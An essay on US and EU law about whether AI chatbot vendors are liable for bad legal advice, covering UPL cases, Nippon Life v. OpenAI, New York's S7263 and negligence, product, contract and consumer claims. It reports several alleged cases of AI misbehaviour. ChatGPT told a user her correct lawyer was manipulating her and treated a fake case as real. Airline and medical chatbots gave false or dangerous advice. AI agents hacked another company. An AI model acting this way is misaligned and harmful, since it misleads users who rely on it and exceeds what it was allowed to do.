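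Companies face further barriers. Under Rule 5.4, lawyers generally can't share legal fees with nonlawyers or practice in a for-profit firm that nonlawyers partly own or direct, although Arizona and Utah have relaxed these limits. Many states also ban corporations from practicing law, even through licensed lawyers they employ. New York's highest court gave the classic reasons in 1910, in a case about a company that wanted to sell legal services to subscribers. The court said that a lawyer's relationship with a client is personal, and that a lawyer on the company's payroll would answer to the company. Illinois passed a ban on corporate practice in 1917.

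These bans exist to protect clients, but they don't impose a lawyer's duties on whoever breaks them. If a vendor tells the tenant that she has ten days to respond when she has five, it may have broken the law by advising her, but it hasn't broken any professional rule requiring it to advise her well. A lawyer, who is allowed to advise her, would have breached a duty to her by making the same mistake. The state can order the vendor to stop giving advice, but the order won't reopen the tenant's case.

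### How courts classed earlier software

Markovich and Friedman's *When technology & regulation clash* traces the conflict between rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) and new products, from self-help books through the document service LegalZoom to generative AI. Books have mostly been safe from these rules. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, which contained forms and instructions, because a book gives every reader the same text and no individual advice.

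Software made that distinction harder to apply. Parsons Technology sold a program called Quicken Family Lawyer, which asked users questions, suggested forms and adapted them to the answers. A Texas committee that enforces the state's law against the unauthorized practice of law sued. In 1999 a federal judge ruled that the program went beyond what a book does, and banned its sale in the state. The Texas legislature responded within months by changing the definition of legal practice to exclude software, websites and similar products that clearly and conspicuously state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The appeals court then set aside the judge's ruling.

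Other states had no such exemption. *In re Reynoso* (2007) concerned a website that prepared bankruptcy papers for people in California, using software the vendor advertised as an expert system that knew the law. The software chose where to put each customer's information on the forms and which property to claim as exempt from creditors, and it supplied the legal citations. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the vendor had practiced law without a licence, because it had claimed legal expertise and given each customer automated but personal advice. The court limited its decision to those facts and left open whether providing software alone could count as practicing law.

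In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), customers in Missouri sued to recover what they had paid for wills and company documents. LegalZoom's website asked them questions and a program filled in the documents, which employees then checked for completeness and consistency. LegalZoom compared this to selling a do-it-yourself kit. The federal judge disagreed because kit buyers fill in the form themselves, whereas LegalZoom took customers' answers and returned a finished document. She gave more weight to the employees' role than to LegalZoom's use of the internet, and let most of the case proceed. The parties settled before trial.

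*Lola v. Skadden* (2015) supports the opposite conclusion, although it was about overtime pay. David Lola, a lawyer who reviewed documents for a large law firm, said he only looked for set search terms, sorted documents into set categories and blacked out passages as instructed. If this was legal practice, he had no right to overtime. A federal appeals court in New York, applying North Carolina's definition of legal practice, let his claim go ahead. It reasoned that someone doing "tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" was not practicing law.

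In that sentence, the court was describing work that needed no legal judgment. The order does not bind later courts, and it was written when software couldn't draft a brief. Read literally, the sentence would narrow the practice of law with every new model until drafting a brief no longer counted as practicing law, which the court can hardly have meant. *Reynoso* is the better guide to a modern chatbot, which adapts its answers to the user's facts far more closely than the bankruptcy website did. *Janson* is less helpful to a person suing over a chatbot, because usually no employee reads the answer before the user does.

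The courts in these cases did not decide whether the work was done well, so a flawless will could have led to the same ruling as one that left out the customer's children. The Texas committee wanted to stop a product, the bankruptcy court's officer was enforcing rules on people who prepare bankruptcy papers, and LegalZoom's customers wanted their money back.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over the help that ChatGPT had given to Graciela Dela Torre. The case is one of the first to accuse the maker of a general-purpose chatbot of practicing law without a licence. The following account comes from Nippon Life's complaint.

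Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer, Nippon Express USA. (Some reports mistakenly call her a former employee of the insurer.) Nippon stopped paying her in November 2021, and she sued. The two sides settled in January 2024. Dela Torre accepted a payment and gave up all her claims, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

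A year later she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, saying that errors and omissions had affected the settlement. He disagreed and reminded her that she had signed a release and that nobody could reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The motion argued, among other things, that the lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

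The judge denied her motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She then filed 21 more motions in the closed case. She also added Nippon to a second lawsuit, where, by Nippon's count, she filed 44 motions and similar papers. One filing cited a 2013 decision that doesn't exist. When ChatGPT was asked about that decision for the complaint, it summarized the decision as though it were real.

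Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

- tortious interference with a contract, for knowingly inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement;
- abuse of process, for helping her use court procedures to harass Nippon;
- the unlicensed practice of law, under Illinois's Attorney Act.

It asks for $300,000 to cover its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asks the court to bar OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois and from giving Dela Torre any more legal help.

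OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued ChatGPT isn't a person and doesn't have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judges in her cases could deal with any bad arguments she made. It also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require, because it only predicts likely words.

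ChatGPT is not a person, which is a good reason not to sue it, but Nippon sued OpenAI, the company that makes it. In a discussion that Thomson Reuters published, one speaker made the same argument about personhood, and another replied that the corporation behind the AI is a person. OpenAI's phrase about knowledge and skill seems to be aimed at Illinois case law, under which a service counts as legal practice if it requires any degree of legal knowledge or skill. But that test is about what the service requires, and working out the grounds on which a federal court will reopen a settled case requires legal knowledge, regardless of how the program does it.

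Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT as an aid to people without lawyers while calling it a mere word predictor. But both claims can be true, since a good textbook on court procedure also helps people without lawyers, and it has no intentions and practices no law. The harder problem for OpenAI is that a textbook would not have read Probst's letter and told Dela Torre that her lawyer was manipulating her.

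In its reply, Nippon shifted its focus from ChatGPT to OpenAI. Kalish reports that Nippon relied on product liability law to argue that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, and claimed that the way OpenAI trained ChatGPT showed an intent to interfere with the settlement. Nippon also alleged that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors how people use the product. But automatic checks for harmful content are poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI had heard of the settlement, and inducing someone to break a contract, in the ordinary sense, involves knowing that the contract exists.

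The two sides have also argued about whether AI can intend anything. Nippon cited the obstacle-course experiments by Gervais and Nay, and OpenAI answered that persistence is not the same as desire. Nippon then pointed the court to OpenAI's own report on an incident in which a swarm of AI agents hacked into another company. OpenAI had called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal. The quotation is awkward for OpenAI, but the incident is weak evidence of whether a chatbot meant to disrupt an insurance settlement in January 2025.

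Nippon also relies on OpenAI's terms of use, which it says did not ban the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until October 29, 2025. It argues that OpenAI therefore knowingly let the practice continue. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* instead dates a ban on relying on ChatGPT for legal advice to October 2024. On either date, ChatGPT would still give legal advice after the ban. If the 2024 date is right, the ban was already in force when Dela Torre uploaded Probst's letter, and it didn't prevent ChatGPT from answering.

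The Attorney Act was an odd choice for the third claim. As Kalish points out, Illinois wrote it with unlicensed individuals in mind, and the state's 1917 ban on corporate practice is the more obvious law to use against a company that allegedly gives legal advice. Nippon didn't plead the 1917 law, so the court could reject the Attorney Act claim without deciding whether OpenAI had violated the ban. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending in October 2026.

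### The user did not sue

Nippon, the insurer opposing Dela Torre, complains that ChatGPT helped her too much and wants an order that would take that help away. A win for Nippon would therefore establish very little about what a vendor owes the person who asks for advice. Lawyers generally owe the other side no duty of competence. If a lawyer had filed the same motions, Nippon could have sued for abuse of process or asked the judge to sanction the lawyer, but it couldn't have complained that the lawyer served the client badly.

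Dela Torre might have had more reason to complain of bad service, if Nippon's account is true. She asked ChatGPT whether to believe her lawyer, who was right, and it told her that he was manipulating her. A competent lawyer giving a second opinion would have read the release and told her that she had almost no chance. She might then have kept her lawyers and avoided a year of filings. She would still struggle to prove damages, because she had already settled her claim and better advice would not have revived it.

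Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, applies *Togstad* to these facts and concludes that ChatGPT's conduct would probably have been the unauthorized practice of law if a person had done it. She is probably right about the result, but she uses the test to decide when a nonlawyer has broken the law, whereas the Minnesota court used it to decide when a lawyer owes someone the duties owed to a client. On her approach, the same request, advice and reliance that gave Joan Togstad a malpractice claim would show only that Dela Torre's adviser should not have given the advice.

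### Unlicensed people and the lawyer's standard of care

Some courts have reasoned that anyone who does legal work without a licence must do it as carefully as a lawyer would, and must compensate the client for any harm if they don't. This is much like the rule for unlicensed drivers, who break the law by driving but must still drive as carefully as everyone else and pay for the damage if they don't.

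In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a California notary drew up a will in which a man left everything to his sister. The notary failed to have it witnessed properly, so the will was invalid and she received only an eighth of the estate. The California Supreme Court held the notary liable to her for the rest. The case is known mainly for allowing a negligence suit by someone who had no contract with the defendant. But the court also counted the notary's illegal practice of law against him, and thought it should not protect him from being sued.

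The Washington Supreme Court was more explicit about the standard in *Bowers v. Transamerica Title Insurance Co.* (1983). Transamerica, which was handling the closing of a property sale, prepared an unsecured promissory note. This meant the sellers would have no claim on the property if the buyer didn't pay, and Transamerica did not warn them of the risk. The court held that Transamerica had practiced law without authority and had to meet a lawyer's standard of care. A lawyer in its position would at least have told the sellers to consider getting independent advice. In 2002 the same court applied a lawyer's standard to the insurer Allstate, after one of its claims adjusters advised an injured woman's family about a settlement and sent them a release to sign.

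The defendants in *Bowers* and the Allstate case were companies that had no law licence and could not have got one, but the court still measured their work against a lawyer's. If courts elsewhere treated a chatbot's vendor the same way, the tenant could sue over the wrong deadline the chatbot gave her by showing that a reasonably careful lawyer would have given the right one.

There is a good case for extending these decisions to vendors. Otherwise a company that practices law illegally would owe its customers less care than one that does so legally, which is hard to defend. The tenant relies on the answer in the same way whatever its source. Vendors also know, or can find out, how often their products make mistakes, and they can spread the cost over millions of users. The argument is particularly strong against a company that advertises its product as a substitute for a lawyer, as DoNotPay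 did before the Federal Trade Commission took action against it under consumer law.

But there are several obstacles. A court would first have to find that the vendor had practiced law, and in Texas a clear disclaimer might be enough to prevent that. Such a broad exemption exempts the vendor from both the ban on unauthorized practice and the standard of care that comes with breaking it. The older cases also differ because in each one an employee or a notary dealt with particular customers and knew, or could easily have learned, what they were trying to do, whereas nobody at OpenAI reads the tenant's question before ChatGPT answers it. A judge might find it more natural to ask whether the company designed and tested its product carefully.

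The standard in *Bowers* could also be rather easy to meet. If the lapse was failing to suggest independent advice, a vendor could add that suggestion to every legal answer. The sellers in *Bowers* could presumably have acted on it, but a tenant who turned to a chatbot because she couldn't afford a lawyer would gain nothing from being told to hire one. A court that took the lawyer's standard seriously would also have to require that the answer give the right deadline.

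A vendor that lost such a case would have been held to a lawyer's standard of care, but not to all of a lawyer's duties. The tenant would get damages if she could prove a loss, but she could not have the vendor disciplined under Rule 1.1. The decision would not by itself require the vendor to keep her secrets, avoid conflicts of interest or follow her case after the chat ended. The vendor's liability would be closer to a lawyer's duty of competence than to the duty of diligence, because the vendor gave her the wrong answer but never undertook to send her a reminder.

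### New York's S7263

A statute that makes vendors liable can avoid some of these difficulties. New York's Senate Bill S7263, in its original form, would have made them liable for legal advice and for advice in more than a dozen other licensed professions. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, presented it as a ban on impersonation. She argued that people should be able to seek damages when a chatbot claims to be a doctor or a lawyer and its advice harms them.

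The original text went much further. Under the identical wording in New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A06545* (2025), an operator could have been liable even if its chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer. Legislators rewrote the bill in May 2026. The version in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) is much closer to Gonzalez's description of what the bill targets, but it omits the users' right to sue, which she had emphasized.

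| | As introduced | S7263-A, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator may not allow | A "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Knowingly, impersonation of a real or fictitious professional that would be unlicensed practice if a person did it |
| Who can go to court | A person who has suffered actual damages | The attorney general |
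| What they can win | Actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was willful | A court order, penalties of up to $15,000 a day and other remedies the court thinks appropriate |
| Whether telling users that it is a chatbot is a defense | No | No |
| What happens if a user deliberately gets around the safeguards | No special provision | The operator is not liable |

Under the original bill, the tenant who was given the wrong deadline could have argued that telling her how long she had to respond was legal advice, that only a lawyer could lawfully give it, and that she lost her case because of it. Under the amended bill, a chatbot that plainly presents itself as a chatbot could give her the same wrong answer without breaking the law. The attorney general could act if the chatbot had introduced itself as her attorney, but the bill contains no provision for the tenant to sue.

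Neither version would have made competence the test. The original bill didn't require a user to show that the operator had been careless. On one reading, a vendor would have been liable for any harmful legal answer, even a mistake a careful lawyer might have made, so it would have faced stricter liability than a lawyer does.

The bill passed the Senate's technology committee 6–0 in February 2026, StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots* reports. A committee of the New York State Bar Association had already backed it in a *Memorandum in Support* (2026), but objected to one bill covering interior designers and land surveyors along with doctors and lawyers. The bar committee wanted the legislature to take one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. Clark (2026), in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*, reports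 that the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, opposed the bill, arguing that it would stop chatbots from providing basic information and invite frivolous lawsuits.

Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, made the most detailed criticism in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He objected that the original bill never defined "substantive", or what it meant for a company to "permit" an answer. It also made no distinction between a chatbot for the public and a tool that a lawyer supervises. The bill borrowed a licensing rule written for "any natural person", so a court would have had to imagine that the chatbot was a human being. The legislature could have partly avoided this last problem by starting from the separate ban on corporations practicing law, which is in the same part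 of New York law.

Roberts also complained that the bill exempted the developers of the underlying models. Both versions exempt a developer that licenses its technology to another company. OpenAI would still be responsible for ChatGPT on its own website, but if a legal startup built a chatbot on an OpenAI model, only the startup would be responsible for that chatbot. The startup may be the better target for a claim about legal deadlines, since it chose to sell legal help, but it is also much more likely to have no money.

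The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists no Senate floor vote and shows that the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, 2026. The bill had also ended up there in June 2025. If the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Free speech and access to justice

Roberts expected the original bill to face serious challenges under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Legal advice consists of words, and punishing a company for providing "information" looks more like censorship than punishing it for pretending to be a lawyer does. The amended bill is easier to defend because the Constitution gives little protection to false claims made to deceive customers.

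Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment limits laws against the unauthorised practice of law. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers without law licences to help New Yorkers answer debt-collection suits. In 2022 a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing its ban on unlicensed practice against them. The appeals court set that order aside in September 2025 and sent the case back. It agreed that the ban restricted the volunteers' speech, but held that the state had to meet a less demanding test than the one the judge had used.

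Vendors also face the problem that it isn't clear whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. A vendor could argue instead that its users have a right to receive information. That argument doesn't depend on the chatbot having anything to express, and it fits a tenant looking up her deadline rather well. But even if it defeated a ban on legal answers, vendors might still have to pay for the harm caused by careless ones.

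The access-to-justice objection is more practical. Roberts predicts that vendors would respond to the original bill by disabling anything close to legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers most and send some paying customers back to lawyers. His prediction is plausible, since refusing to give legal help is cheaper for a vendor than defending lawsuits. People without lawyers are also a large group. Pierga reports that they filed half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025.

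These litigants also bear the risk of bad help. Courts read their filings generously but usually hold the litigants themselves to the same rules as lawyers. Pierga describes a Missouri appeals court that made a self-represented litigant pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal containing invented cases. In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago let another off with a reminder that "accuracy and honesty matter". Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor whom Pierga interviewed, compares AI with the books of legal forms that such litigants have long used, but warns that AI can look convincing when it is wrong.

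The access objection is strongest against a ban, which would remove good answers along with bad ones. It is weaker against a duty of care, which would let a vendor answer the tenant as long as it paid for careless mistakes. Some vendors would still withdraw, particularly those that earn nothing from the legal answers they give. Others might keep answering and invest in getting deadlines right. Regulators can also decline to enforce existing UPL laws against useful tools, as Colorado has with its enforcement policy, but a promise not to prosecute a vendor doesn't by itself give the tenant a right to a competent answer.

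## What a vendor owes under ordinary negligence, product, contract and consumer law

A user who loses money because of a bad legal answer could try suing the vendor under negligence, product liability, contract or consumer protection law, none of which depends on the vendor having a law licence.

Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist in California, where an injured person generally has two years to sue. Twenty months later she describes the crash to an AI tool and asks whether she has a claim. The tool replies, correctly, that the driver seems to have been at fault and that she could claim for her medical bills, lost pay and pain. It does not mention the time limit. She decides to finish her physiotherapy first, and contacts the driver's insurer 26 months after the crash, when the insurer no longer has any reason to pay her. If she had sued in time, she would have won $100,000.

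Joan Togstad recovered damages from a law firm for much the same omission. The cyclist can sue only the vendor, which she pays $20 a month.

### Negligence and financial loss

To succeed in negligence, the cyclist has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss, and duty is the main obstacle. Companies must generally take care not to injure people or damage their property, but under the economic loss rule they have no general duty to avoid costing people money. Although the cyclist was physically injured, the van caused that injury, and the tool only made her lose the right to sue over it.

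Courts adopted the rule partly because one careless act can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a gas leak drove away the residents of a Los Angeles neighborhood. Legal malpractice is an established exception, so a lawyer's client can sue over a lost claim. Without a lawyer-client relationship, the cyclist needs another exception.

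In California, the vendor might owe the cyclist a duty to avoid causing her financial loss. Courts there sometimes recognize such a duty after weighing factors from *Biakanja*, the case about the notary's invalid will. These include how directly the work was meant to affect the person, how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how blameworthy that conduct was. Several of these factors favor the cyclist. The tool wrote its answer for her alone, and anyone who knows injury law could foresee the harm from leaving out the deadline.

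But the woman who sued the notary had no contract with him, whereas the cyclist accepted the vendor's terms of use. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), a man who had lost his home sued his bank for carelessly handling his requests to change the terms of his loans. The California Supreme Court held that he could not recover in negligence because his claim was not independent of the loan contract. A vendor would argue that the cyclist, too, has only the rights its terms give her. Her best reply is that some courts hold unlicensed people who do legal work to a lawyer's standard of care.

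A company can also assume a duty by starting to help someone. Under section 323 of the American Law Institute's older restatement of tort law, anyone who undertakes a service that another person needs for protection must perform it with reasonable care, even if the service is free. But that section covers physical harm, so it is an awkward basis for a claim over a lost lawsuit. The cyclist would have a better argument if the vendor had offered to track her deadlines, because she could then say she had stopped tracking them herself.

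She would also have to prove carelessness, and a bad answer alone may not be enough. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown a lack of reasonable care, since OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. The judge did not accept that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself.

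The cyclist could make the narrower complaint that the vendor must know people ask about injury claims and could have cheaply tested whether the answers mention time limits. She would probably recover nothing under the usual rule, but she could recover up to $100,000 if a court recognized a duty.

### Silence, false statements and Moffatt v. Air Canada

Negligent misrepresentation is an exception to the economic loss rule that covers people who carelessly give others false information in the course of business. The American Law Institute's version applies to information supplied to guide people "in their business transactions", which doesn't obviously include an injury claim. California courts also require a positive statement, and the tool never made one about the deadline.

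If the tool had told the cyclist that she had three years to sue, she could have complained about a false statement. The law therefore treats her better if the tool gives the wrong deadline than if it gives none. This seems backward, because she could at least check a stated deadline.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision to hold a company liable for its chatbot's false statement. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt was booking flights and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that travelers could apply for the reduced fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied within days, but got no refund.

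Under Canadian law, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal in British Columbia, found that the airline owed this duty because of the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

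The decision is good authority that a company can't blame its chatbot, but it helps the cyclist little beyond that. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in another country, and the chatbot misdescribed the airline's own refund policy, which the airline could hardly claim not to know. Rivers also didn't have to decide whether Air Canada's contract terms protected it, because the airline tried to rely on them without producing them, which a large AI company would not do.

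### Proving that the lost claim would have won

Even if the vendor owed the cyclist a duty and broke it, she would still have to prove what her lost claim was worth. She would in effect have to try the case against the van driver within her case against the vendor, with older evidence and a driver who has no reason to help. A client who sues a lawyer bears the same burden.

She must show that she would probably have sued in time if the tool had mentioned the deadline, and that she would probably have won. Recovery is usually all or nothing. If the evidence shows she had a 60% chance of beating the driver, she can recover the full $100,000, but at 45% she gets nothing. A rule that paid for lost chances would give her $60,000 in the first case and $45,000 in the second, but American courts have mostly refused to apply such a rule to lost lawsuits.

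In California and many other states, she must also show that she could have collected the money. If the driver had no assets and only $50,000 of insurance, the lost claim was worth $50,000. The jury can reduce the award further for her own carelessness. If the tool had also suggested that she see a lawyer, and the jury found her 40% responsible for ignoring the suggestion, a $100,000 award would fall to $60,000.

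### Product liability

In a strict product liability claim, the cyclist would have to prove that the vendor sold a product with a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused her harm. She wouldn't have to prove that the vendor was careless. She could argue that a tool for legal questions is defectively designed if it discusses an injury claim without asking when and where the injury happened.

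She would first have to persuade a court that the tool is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that courts in social media cases are divided on this question, and that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in twelve lawsuits over psychological and physical harm. A San Francisco judge combined the lawsuits for joint handling in February 2026, in an order entitled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

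In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the Florida suicide case, the judge who declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech also accepted that the Character.AI app could be a product. She limited this to complaints about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and excluded complaints about the ideas it expressed. The cyclist's complaint could be either kind, because failing to ask about dates seems like a design fault, while failing to mention time limits seems like a fault in the content.

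Courts have long been reluctant to treat bad content as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had used an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the information in the book wasn't a product. It distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing the charts to a compass, which people use rather than read. A chatbot is somewhat like both a book and a compass, because people read its answers and also use it as a tool.

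It is also difficult to show that the vendor could have designed the tool better. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows at a precise level why a generative model chooses certain words. This would be a serious problem if the cyclist had to explain why the model omitted the deadline, but a safer design need not depend on that explanation. The vendor could add ordinary software that detects an injury question, asks for the date and state, and displays the time limit from a checked list.

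AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. The law fits this example poorly because no one outside the company supplied the answer.

Even if the cyclist won all these arguments, she would probably recover nothing for her lost lawsuit, because strict product liability generally covers only bodily injury and damage to property other than the product itself.

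### The revised European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's own device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Companies cannot use contract terms to exclude or limit this liability.

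The directive covers these kinds of loss:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes.

The directive's introductory text specifies that purely financial loss does not by itself create liability. A cyclist in Lyon who lost a €100,000 claim would therefore get no compensation under it, even though she would have far less to prove about the software. She might be compensated under French tort law, which has no general bar on recovering purely financial loss.

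Bad advice may fall outside the directive even when it causes an injury. In 2021, under the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that injured a reader by recommending that grated horseradish be left on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps the principle that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is information or the working of the software. Treating it as the working of the software seems more natural when the tool calculates a deadline from the user's answers to its questions, but a vendor can be expected to argue that it is information.

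### Contract terms and liability caps

For a contract claim, the cyclist has to show that the vendor broke a promise and that the breach caused her loss. Her main obstacle is that vendors promise very little. In the terms of use it adopted for individual users in December 2024, OpenAI offers the service "as is", tells users not to rely on its output "as a substitute for professional advice", and caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months. At $20 a month, the cyclist's cap would be $240, or 0.24% of what she lost, and with a free account it would be $100.

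The terms also send most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. Companies that specialize in legal help disclaim responsibility too. LegalZoom, the document service, has long told website visitors that it is "not a law firm or a substitute for an attorney".

Courts do not enforce every clause of this kind. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to sign away his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because the hospital provided an essential public service and the patient had no real power to bargain. The cyclist could argue that legal help is similarly essential. That argument is fairly strong against a company that sells legal help to people who can't afford lawyers, but weaker against one whose customers mostly want other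 things, such as recipes and essays. California also won't let a company excuse itself in advance from liability for fraud or gross negligence.

Even without the cap on damages, the cyclist would still need to show a broken promise or a duty in tort. If the vendor had promised in writing to identify every deadline that applied to her, she would have a real contract claim. Under ordinary terms, she can expect a refund at best.

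A lawyer who put such a cap in a client's contract would normally break Model Rule 1.8(h). California's version forbids these caps even when a separate lawyer represents the client. The ABA's comments explain that these limits would probably undermine competent and diligent work, and that many clients can't judge whether to accept one before anything has gone wrong. Both reasons apply equally to someone clicking through terms of use.

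The rule still leaves lawyers some protection. Its comments allow a lawyer to ask a client to agree to arbitrate malpractice claims, if the client understands the agreement and it is otherwise enforceable. Lawyers can also limit the work they agree to do, but even a lawyer hired only to estimate the value of the cyclist's claim could hardly do so without noticing that it was about to expire.

### DoNotPay and deceptive advertising

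Consumer protection law is mainly about whether a company deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it against DoNotPay, a subscription service advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company presented its service as an adequate substitute for a human lawyer's expertise without testing whether the "AI lawyer" performed at a human lawyer's level when it gave advice and drafted documents. The FTC also said the company had not hired or retained lawyers to check the accuracy of its legal features.

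The commission approved its final order by five votes to none in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It can't advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

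The order deals with DoNotPay's advertising and requires no particular quality of legal work. A company could comply by describing a poor service accurately. *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services* (Markovich, 2026) quotes a concurring statement in which Commissioner Andrew Ferguson made much the same point. He wrote that the commission does not enforce state licensing laws. He also doubted that the public would benefit from aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly against a system that gave accurate advice, or against a company that honestly advertised something less.

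The whole $193,000 payment would not cover two claims the size of the cyclist's. The federal law that the FTC enforced also gives individuals like her no right to sue.

State consumer laws let individuals sue, but what they can win varies. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the cyclist could at most get back what she had paid. The state's Consumers Legal Remedies Act is more promising because it allows actual damages and does not let companies make customers waive its protections. If the vendor had advertised the tool as a replacement for a lawyer, and she had bought a subscription for that reason, she could ask for the full $100,000. The vendor would reply that software is neither a "good" nor a "service" under that law, and some federal judges have accepted that argument. A user with a free account would also struggle to prove a sale. If the vendor had advertised an all-purpose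 assistant that can make mistakes, it would not have deceived her, and she would probably recover nothing.

State attorneys general can bring consumer cases without waiting for a user to sue. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against the company on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble claims that Meta settled in August. Such suits may change how vendors design and advertise chatbots, but they are only an indirect substitute for an individual's lost claim.

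### Lawsuits over medical advice

Claims over a chatbot's medical advice raise many of the same questions about duty, products and disclaimers as claims over legal advice. In July 2026, Scott Winters of Florida sued OpenAI and Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage of an artery in the lungs, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he also accuses the company of practicing medicine without a licence.

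Other plaintiffs have made similar accusations. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The plaintiffs have yet to prove that OpenAI is liable.

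Winters and the cyclist both complain that a chatbot discussed a problem without conveying that it was urgent. But Winters alleges a bodily injury, so the economic loss rule does not bar his claim. If he wins, the cyclist could cite the decision to show that a vendor can owe its users a duty of care, and perhaps that a general disclaimer does not excuse a dangerous answer. The decision would not establish, however, that a vendor must pay for a lost lawsuit.

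Early in *Garcia*, the judge accepted that a chatbot company could owe a duty because it had released a product that created a foreseeable risk it could control. This reasoning, too, depended on a risk of physical harm. According to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, the parties have since agreed to settle, so the case is unlikely to produce a final ruling on liability.

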